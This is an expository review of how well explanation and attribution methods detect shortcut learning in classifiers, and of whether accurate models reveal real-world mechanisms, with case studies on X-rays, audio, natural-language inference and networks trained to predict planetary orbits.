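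| Knee | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Dog breed | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.42 |

The flawed networks' maps highlighted the tag when it was in the image. But the clean networks' maps highlighted it almost as strongly, and more strongly for dog breeds, although adding the tag hardly changed their predictions. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on the tag.

When the images had no tag, the two networks' maps differed, but they could not highlight the tag because it was absent. The blurred background was even harder to detect, and the attribution methods did not reliably reveal it even when the researchers knew about it.

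The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median rating of a flawed classifier was 4 among people who saw only its predictions. It was 3 among those who saw an explanation without a warning about possible shortcuts, so the explanations raised some doubt but did not lead people to reject the classifier. The median fell to 2 only among people who were warned and also saw results from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a classifier responds to a concept the user defines.

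*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some types of explanation may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It puts all types on one scale by comparing explanations of flawed and clean models. A reliable difference would show that the explanations contain information about the flaw, but an auditor needs a clean model to see the difference and still has to work out what caused it.

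### Importance without association

Attribution methods can also highlight features unrelated to the label. Haufe and colleagues propose that a method should at least have the statistical association property, meaning that every feature to which it gives significant importance is statistically associated with the label. They report that gradients, LRP, LIME and SHAP, among others, lack this property.

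This happens because these methods examine the model without accounting for how its features are related. In a linear model, the gradient for a feature is its weight, and LIME recovers the same weight. The common version of the Shapley value is the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average. All three therefore give importance to suppressor variables. In the earlier model Y = X₁ + X₂, for example, X₂ is unrelated to Y but has a weight of 1.

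In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derive exact formulas for a classification problem with one informative feature and one suppressor, and show that measuring importance by shuffling a feature's values has the same weakness. If the noise in the two features has variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, shuffling the informative feature raises the squared error by 1.91 and shuffling the suppressor raises it by 0.51.

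In photographs, lighting or weather can be a suppressor. For example, a network may use the background's brightness to correct an object's apparent colour. An auditor who sees the background highlighted might then wrongly reject the network.

Defenders of attribution can reply that it describes the model, not the data. The model adds X₂, and changing X₂ alone would change its output, so a faithful explanation has to include it. Haufe and colleagues answer that people use these explanations to diagnose faults, make discoveries and choose treatments, and that faithfulness to the model is not enough for any of these. They also question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. In the example, X₁ equals Y − X₂. If X₂ rises by 1 in the real world, X₁ falls by 1, and the model's output stays the same. The output changes only if someone edits X₂ but not X₁, which creates a case that could not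 occur naturally.

The defenders are right that an auditor looking for shortcuts wants to know what the model computes. But importance alone can't show whether a highlighted cue is a shortcut or a correction. Neither the activation pattern nor the association property can separate shortcuts from core features. The auditor can learn more by counting how often the cue occurs with each label in the training data. If it is equally common with every label, it can't be a shortcut on its own, though it may matter in combination with something else.

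### Removing a cue from inside the model

Some methods look for concepts in a model's internal activity and then intervene on them. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses such a method to repair a classifier whose training data had no exceptions to the shortcut. Deep feature reweighting and similar repairs would not work there because they need some cases where the shortcut fails.

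The classifier had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The researchers built it on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and then took these steps:

1. Train sparse autoencoders on the language model's activity. These are networks that rewrite the activity as a sum of a few components from a large set, many of which have a recognisable meaning.
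2. Estimate how the classifier's output would change if each component were zero. A quick estimate is minus the component's strength times the gradient of the output with respect to that strength. Marks and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten points between zero and full strength, because it can change along the way.
3. Select the components with the largest effects, which left 67. For each one, read the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely, and judge whether it is relevant to the profession.
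4. Set the irrelevant components to zero. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women.
5. If necessary, train the edited classifier again on the same data.

They tested the result on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses:

| Classifier | Answers that match profession | Answers that match gender | Profession accuracy on the worst group |
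|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 components removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 components removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Editing and retraining worked almost as well as training on balanced data, even though the repair used no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. The researchers used their own judgement about what was relevant instead. They couldn't do the same with individual neurons, because hardly any had a meaning they could recognise.

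The researchers who judged the components had chosen the gender cue themselves, so this was not quite a test of finding an unknown shortcut. The autoencoders also missed 1% to 15% of the variation in the model's activity, and a shortcut in that remainder would stay hidden. Applying the method to a larger model requires training autoencoders for that model, which takes a lot of compute.

### Searches that test what they find

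Unlike a heatmap, Ravuru and Srivastava's search for surface patterns in MultiNLI names each cue and tests whether the classifier uses it. A language model proposes the patterns without access to the labels and writes each one as a rule that a computer can run, such as whether the second sentence contains "never". Running the rule on the whole dataset shows how strongly the pattern is associated with each label. The same rule later confirms that an edited sentence no longer contains the pattern.

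Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as a shortcut only if removing it significantly lowers the probability of the associated label, by more than 3 percentage points on average. The strength of an association was a poor predictor of whether a model relied on it. When the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", the odds of contradiction were ten times as high, but neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on this combination.

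They also ran the search on film reviews, where it should find no shortcuts because words such as "wonderful" predict a positive label for a legitimate reason. The search identified none of the 13 such patterns they could test as a shortcut. Removing these patterns while preserving the review's sentiment changed the predictions by less than one percentage point on average. This control used only one type of network and one training run.

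The rules can also replace hand-made group labels. On the toxic-comment dataset CivilComments, the search found mentions of six of the eight social groups in the official list, missing only "male" and "female". Deep feature reweighting with these rules raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, similar to the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues had reached with hand-labelled groups.

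The search can't find shortcuts that are hard to express as rules, such as topic or style. Of the 100 edits checked, six had changed the correct label, and when several patterns occurred together, the edit removed them all, so the measurements may overstate each pattern's effect.

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, developed a method for finding unknown shortcuts in classifiers of sound recordings. They silenced short segments of each clip to find those that most affected the classifier's answer, and kept roughly the top tenth. They then used six audio-language models to describe these segments, and another language model to find concepts that recurred in one class but not in the others. The method reported a concept only if at least three of the six models had produced it.

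Five classifiers were trained on clips in which the target sound always occurred with another sound, then each was tested with and without the second sound. Each score is the average of two accuracies, one on the target sound and one on all other sounds, so guessing would give 50%.

| Target sound | Second sound | Score with it | Score without it | Concept reported for the second sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
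| Applause | laughter | 94% | 87% | "laughter" |
| Car | male speech | 90% | 77% | "male speech" |
| Liquid | female speech | 85% | 58% | "speaking" |
| Bird | wind | 89% | 71% | "continuous sound" |
| Dog | clock | 79% | 80% | none |

Four classifiers had learned their shortcuts, and the search clearly identified three of them. For the bird classifier, it reported only a "continuous sound", although an auditor who listened to the selected segments could probably have recognised the wind. Only one of the six audio-language models identified the wind. The dog classifier had not learned its shortcut, and the search correctly reported no clock.

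The researchers report no false alarms, meaning the search never named the second sound for a classifier that had not learned to rely on it. But for the clean applause classifier, the search also named "beep", "explosion" and "crowd noise". The explosion was probably applause that the audio-language models misidentified, and the beep may have been music cut short by the silencing. The crowd noise was real and occurred in 21 of the 30 clips. An auditor who didn't know which shortcut to expect would have had to investigate all three.

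### How to run the search

1. Propose cues from one part of the data. Useful sources are groups of similar heatmaps, concepts that recur in a model's explanations, and what is known about how people collected the cases.
2. Count how often each cue occurs with each label in the training data.
3. On cases from another part of the data, run contrast tests in both directions: change only the cue, removing it where it is present and adding it where it is absent. As a control, make an edit of the same size somewhere else in each case.
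4. Measure the average change in the predicted log-odds and the share of predictions that switch, and subtract the change caused by the control edits.
5. Repeat the whole search, including the first step, on a model known to be clean. One way to get such a model is to train the same type of network on data in which the suspected cue is equally common with every label. Any cue that seems equally important in both models is probably a false alarm.
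6. Repeat it on a model with a planted flaw of a similar kind. If the search misses the planted flaw, finding nothing in the original model means little.

Suppose an auditor adds a hospital tag to 200 X-rays, and the suspect model changes 120 of its answers to "diseased". If a clean model changes 6, the suspect model very probably relies on the tag. If the clean model changes 110, the edit is probably affecting both models in some other way, for example by covering part of the bone.

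The comparison also helps when there are many candidate cues. If the auditor tests 20 harmless cues at the usual 5% significance level, about one will appear significant by chance, whether the model is clean or flawed. But the auditor can only know that a model is clean of the cues somebody has checked. The clean applause classifier was trained on clips without laughter, but many of them contained crowd noise, so it may have used that noise as a shortcut.

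## From what the model computes to how the world works

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that a model's accuracy and the faithfulness of its explanation, however high both are, cannot justify the conclusion that the world works the way the model does. Researchers often draw this conclusion when a model predicts accurately at new sites, nobody has found a shortcut, and a faithful explanation shows which features the model relies on. For example, if a model of a disease relies on a certain protein, they may infer that the protein causes the disease.

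### Two checks that leave out the mechanism

Accuracy tests compare a model's predictions with recorded outcomes, and faithfulness tests compare an explanation of the model with the model itself. Neither checks whether a conclusion about causes and mechanisms in the world is correct.

A falling ball shows the problem. Measure time in equal intervals, and take the distance that the ball falls in the first interval as one unit. Without air resistance, a dropped ball has then fallen 1, 4, 9 and 16 units after one, two, three and four intervals. Two models predict this perfectly:

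- The squaring model multiplies the number of intervals by itself.
- The speed model keeps a running speed that starts at 1 and rises by 2 every interval, and adds it to the distance: 1, 1 + 3, 1 + 3 + 5, and so on.

Faithful explanations of the two models would describe different mechanisms, and any record of dropped balls would support the squaring model's mechanism exactly as much as the other model's.

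To decide between the two models, someone has to intervene, for example by catching the ball after three intervals and releasing it again from rest. One interval later it has fallen 9 + 1 = 10 units. The squaring model uses only the elapsed time, so it predicts 16. The speed model also predicts 16 if nobody adjusts it, but resetting its speed to 1 gives the correct 10, so the speed in the model corresponds to something real that a hand can change. The idea for the test came from knowing that a hand can stop a ball, which neither model includes.

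Oh and Jin add a medical example. If the patient's position matches the diagnosis in every available X-ray, a model that uses position to predict the diagnosis will pass every external test, as will a model using any other shortcut that holds at all the test sites. An X-ray of one sick patient positioned like the healthy patients would expose the shortcut, but finding or creating such a case requires knowledge of disease and hospitals that the two tests do not provide.

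One reply is to build known causes into the model, so that a faithful explanation has to describe the real structure. Oh and Jin accept that this can work, but point out that the structure then comes from the builder's assumptions. They also accept that a faithful explanation can suggest how something might work, if other evidence makes the suggestion worth investigating.

The argument has less force when the tests include interventions. The squaring model would have failed if the test set had included balls caught by a hand. Two models that predict every intervention correctly may still differ in finer detail, but a doctor deciding whether to give a drug needs to know its effect, not every chemical step. Accurate predictions in a randomised trial can establish that effect, but somebody still has to know that the data came from a randomised trial.

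### Is accuracy evidence about nature?

Breiman, who described the Rashomon effect, argued that a more accurate model yields more reliable information about nature. In *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) cite his medical example, in which analysing a machine-learning model led to more correct conclusions than a standard statistical model did. They agree that a poorly fitting model is an unreliable guide to the phenomenon. High error can itself be a finding, since it can mean that the features contain little information about the outcome.

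The statistician Galit Shmueli separated the two goals in 2010. Del Giudice (2024), in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, quotes her remark that "the 'wrong' model can sometimes predict better than the correct one". A short calculation shows how. Suppose a feature with a variance of 1 has a true weight of 0.1, and the residual variance is 1. Leaving the feature out adds its squared weight to the average squared error:

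added error without the feature = 0.1² = 0.01

Including it adds roughly the variance of the estimated weight:

added error with the feature = residual variance / number of cases

With 50 cases the second figure is 0.02, so the model that wrongly omits the feature predicts better on average. With 1,000 cases the figure falls to 0.001, and the correct model predicts better.

Del Giudice uses the term "prediction-explanation fallacy" for treating a model built for prediction as an explanation without considering such trade-offs. For instance, psychologists draw networks of symptoms using versions of LASSO, a penalised regression that sets many weights to zero. The method tends to return a network with few connections even when the real network has many, especially in small samples. A feature may also look important because researchers measured it more precisely than the others. Or it may improve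 prediction while distorting the weights of other features, as lung disease may have distorted the weight on smoking in the COVID-19 study.

Del Giudice adds that someone who commits the fallacy may still reach a correct conclusion, and that models with very many weights can have little bias, though they are hard to interpret. Accuracy is therefore some evidence about nature, mainly because a model that predicts badly has probably missed something. But accuracy cannot show which parts of an accurate model are true.

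### Using a model to describe its data

Freiesleben and colleagues defend a more limited use of accurate models. They accept that a single weight in a neural network usually doesn't correspond to anything in the world, but argue that a suitable summary of the whole model can correspond to a property of the data's distribution.

One example uses real records from Portuguese schools, with grades from 0 to 20. A linear model predicts a maths grade of 10.46 for a student with an average Portuguese grade, plus 0.77 for each further point in Portuguese. A neural network that uses all the available features, such as age and parents' education, lowers the average squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but has no single weight for Portuguese. To recover the relationship between the two grades, the researcher averages the network's predictions for all students with a given Portuguese grade. If the network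 were the best possible model, this average would equal the expected maths grade of those students.

On average, maths grades appear to rise with Portuguese grades between about 8 and 17. Few students fall outside that range, and the confidence intervals there are too wide to support a conclusion.

This kind of inference has several conditions:

- The cases are independent draws from one source, and the conclusion is about that source.
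- The best possible model, together with knowledge of how the features are distributed, would answer the question.
- A small error in the model causes only a small error in the summary.
- The summary uses realistic cases. Combining one student's Portuguese grade with another student's remaining features may describe a student who could not exist.
- The researcher reports the uncertainty from both the limited data and the imperfect model.

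The usual confidence interval for the last condition assumes that the training procedure finds the best model on average, an assumption nobody can test. The clinical networks that all learned the same nonexistent interaction violate it, so an interval around their average could be narrow and still exclude the true value. Any errors in the records, such as missing deaths, also affect the summary.

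Freiesleben and colleagues limit their claim to associations. The summary can show that students with better Portuguese grades have better maths grades, but not whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve their maths. They do list exceptions, and the earlier drug example illustrates one. Because patients there are on average 0.5 units sicker for each extra unit of dose, the perfect model, health = dose − 3 × severity, supports two different summaries:

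| How to average the predictions | Change in health per unit of dose |
|---|---|
| Over the patients who actually received each dose | 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Over all patients, after giving everyone the same dose and leaving severity unchanged | 1 |

The first is the association in the records. The second is the effect of the drug, if severity is the only confounder. In general, the second average gives a causal effect if the other features block every backdoor path (a path to the outcome that starts with an arrow into the dose) and the dose affects none of them. A model trained without severity would give −0.5 for both, and its predictions would not reveal that the association differs from the drug's effect.

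### Evidence from outside the model

The philosopher Emily Sullivan (2022) argues that the main obstacle to understanding is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. In her view, even an opaque model can help people understand something if this evidence is strong. For example, doctors know how infection produces cloudy patches in a lung X-ray, so a good deal of medical knowledge supports a model that relies on those patches, while none supports a model that relies on the patient's position.

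In *Causal scientific explanations from machine learning*, Buijsman (2023) sides with Sullivan's critics and proposes using machine learning within causal inference instead of interpreting a predictive model. Researchers first draw a graph of which variables influence which, then estimate the strength of each influence. Machine learning can help with both steps.

Suppose we record three variables, A, B and C, and no unrecorded variable influences more than one of them. If A and C are unrelated overall but related among cases with the same value of B, then A and C both cause B. If A and C are related overall but unrelated among cases with the same value of B, three explanations fit equally well: A causes B, which causes C; C causes B, which causes A; or B causes both. Collecting more cases of the same kind would not show which is right.

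Buijsman describes using a classifier to test whether two variables, A and C, are unrelated once a third, B, is known. Researchers generate artificial cases in which this is true, then train the classifier to tell them from real cases. If it does no better than guessing, A and C are probably unrelated once B is known in the real data too.

Other methods search for the graph that best fits the data, but the graphs they find often include wrong arrows. Researchers can also extract a causal graph from an ordinary predictive model. Buijsman expects such graphs to miss many confounders and treats them as a starting point. He cites the computer scientist Judea Pearl's principle that every causal conclusion from observational data depends on at least one causal assumption not tested against the data.

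### A network that predicts orbits

Planetary motion offers a good test of these arguments because everyone knows the right answer. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which predicts their positions well. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that applies to much else:

force = constant × (mass of the planet × mass of the star) / distance²

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained only to predict positions would take the second step. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position in each sequence. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in held-out data. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of what it would have been if the model had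 assumed the planet stayed still.

Their first test looked at how the network generalises. They created 100 small datasets in which the answers depended in a simple way on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities that determine an orbit in Newton's theory. They trained a separate copy of the network on each dataset and compared the copies' answers for new orbits. If the network had organised orbits by these quantities, it should have given similar answers for orbits with similar quantities. Instead, it often gave similar answers for very different orbits and different answers for similar ones.

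In the second test, the researchers trained the network further on the true forces on the planets of our solar system at 1% of the points, then had it predict the forces at the rest. Its predictions were poor. A simple method that averages the two most similar known cases predicted the forces well when given the true masses, positions and velocities.

They then trained the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers, to the network's predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of systems, and none was Newton's law. In one formula, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, so it did not depend on distance. When applied to the simple method's predictions, the search found Newton's law in all five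 samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned rules of thumb for particular tasks. They found something similar in networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. When the researchers had these networks reconstruct the board, the result was often wrong but allowed exactly the same next moves as the real board. The networks had learned what they needed to predict moves, but not the full position.

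A light planet and a heavy planet follow almost the same path around a star, so a planet's positions don't reveal its mass, which is part of Newton's formula. One objection is therefore that the network lacked information the simple method had. The researchers reduced this problem by including two true forces from each test system in the training data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose paths do reveal the masses, and the resulting formula was still wrong. In the test on our solar system, they rescaled the forces within each orbit so that the masses did not matter.

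They also gave three language models from 2025 the positions of a planet and ten true forces, without saying the numbers were forces. Most predictions were poor. The test used only five solar systems, and the models are now old.

### What the 2026 studies added

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of trainable numbers. These lists started out random, so those of neighbouring bins were initially no more alike than those of distant ones. Even after training, the best linear formula for recovering a bin's position from its numbers explained only 86% of the variance. Without an accurate map of space, a network can hardly calculate distances or a force that depends on them.

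Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates directly and added noise during training, so that small errors would not build up in long forecasts. This improved the forecasts but did not produce Newton's law. What mattered was how many past positions the network received. For short time steps, Newton's theory implies:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

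The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line. To do better with only two positions, the network has to work out the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and follow the curve instead. The researchers then measured how well a linear formula could read the force, or the dimensions of the ellipse, from the network's internal activity:

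| Past positions available | Variance in force explained | Variance in the ellipse's dimensions explained | Long forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% | less accurate |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% | more accurate |

The network that represented the force more precisely made worse forecasts. This is evidence against using accuracy to choose the model closest to the mechanism, although the ellipses in the other network are real too.

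The result has limits. Every simulated star had the same mass, so the planet's position alone determined its acceleration. If the masses had varied, two positions would not have been enough to determine it. A linear formula shows that the network contains the information, but not that the network uses it. The researchers also chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's theory. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes the same point about an imagined network with Kepler's geometry built in, noting that it starts from Kepler's assumption that planets move around the Sun on simple paths.

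In November 2026, Christou, Kar and colleagues added physical structure to networks like those of Vafa and colleagues (*Where Structure Enters a World Model*). They trained each network further on 25 true forces per orbit and measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine averaged 0.337 for an ordinary network and 0.544 for one that used positions relative to the star and learned to predict how its own internal activity would change. A constant error of 57 degrees would also give 0.544, so the improved network was still far from Newton's law. The comparison used only one training run of each network.

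Here, too, the most accurate network was less physically consistent than a less accurate one. Angular momentum, a measure of a planet's rotation around its star, stays constant in a real orbit, but it drifted more in the most accurate network's forecasts than in those of a network with three times the squared error.

Other networks have reproduced physical laws without being trained on them. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) trained a model on positions and velocities from simulated orbits and compared the frequencies in the model's internal activity with the sizes of the orbits. Under Kepler's third law, frequency is proportional to orbit size raised to the power −1.5, and the fitted power was −1.4991. The law describes a regularity in the orbits, however, not the force that produces them.

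*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) reports that a video model trained on computer-generated lamps made a lamp in a real photograph swing in time with the equation of motion. The paper defines a law as learned if the model's responses obey it in new cases, whatever happens inside the model. Accurate predictions in new conditions are the right evidence under that definition, but they support a claim about the model's behaviour, not its mechanism.

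In all these studies, the researchers knew the law before they looked for it. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their test requires someone to specify the theory in advance. When nobody knows the right theory, researchers need another way to decide whether a learned relationship is real.

### From a weight to a test

A good start is to look for another explanation that would produce the same accuracy. Ryali and colleagues trained networks to distinguish women from men by their brain activity and inferred that women's and men's brains are organised differently. Lockhart et al. (2025), in *Not so binary or generalizable brain sex differences with artificial neural networks*, reply that brain size drives the accuracy of such classifiers, even those that use measures of activity. Either explanation would produce high accuracy in the population as a whole, but if size is the whole explanation,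 accuracy should fall to about 50% among women and men whose brains are the same size.

A causal claim needs a little more, as an invented example can show from beginning to end. A hospital's nurses try to phone every patient after discharge and reach 60% of them. Of the patients they reach, 12% are back in hospital within 30 days, compared with 20% of the others. A logistic regression with "reached by phone" as its only feature learns this weight:

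ln[(0.12 / 0.88) / (0.20 / 0.80)] = −0.61

The same pattern appears at other hospitals that phone their patients, and the weight describes the model exactly. But the hospital wants to know whether the calls keep patients healthy.

**How the data arose.** The nurses try to call everyone, but someone who is very ill may not answer. The records don't include how ill each patient was after discharge, which may influence both the feature and the outcome. The label also needs checking, because if the hospital counts only patients who return to its own wards, it will miss those who go elsewhere. Insurance records could fill that gap.

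**Name a rival explanation.** The calls may do nothing, and healthier patients may simply be more likely to pick up the phone.

**Find a prediction on which the two explanations differ.** They agree about the existing records, in which 0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 20% = 15.2% of all patients return. They disagree about what would happen if the nurses stopped calling:

| Explanation | Return rate with calls | Return rate without calls |
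|---|---|---|
| The calls cause the whole difference | 15.2% | 20.0% |
| Healthier patients answer the phone | 15.2% | 15.2% |

The hospital randomly assigns patients to two groups of 10,000 and calls only one group. The standard error of the difference between their return rates is then about 0.5 percentage points, small enough to tell the two explanations apart. The comparison has to include everyone the nurses tried to call, because counting only those who answered would bring back the original problem.

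Suppose 17.0% of the patients without calls return. The difference is 1.8 points, so each explanation is partly right. If a call affects only patients who answer it, the effect on them is 1.8 / 0.6 = 3 points. Without the call, 15% of them would have returned instead of 12%. The weight for that effect is −0.26, less than half the size of the weight the model learned.

If the hospital is unwilling to withhold calls, an unplanned interruption may do instead. A telephone fault that stopped the calls for two months would be suitable if nothing else changed at the same time, and the return rate at a neighbouring hospital over the same months could show whether the season made a difference. A shortage of nurses would be a poor substitute because it would probably affect care on the wards as well as the calls.

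The trial measures the effect of a call from a nurse, but it doesn't show which part of the call helps. Patients may benefit from a reminder to take their medicine, or the nurse may notice a problem early. If the hospital wanted to replace the nurses with recorded reminders, it would have to test the reminders separately.
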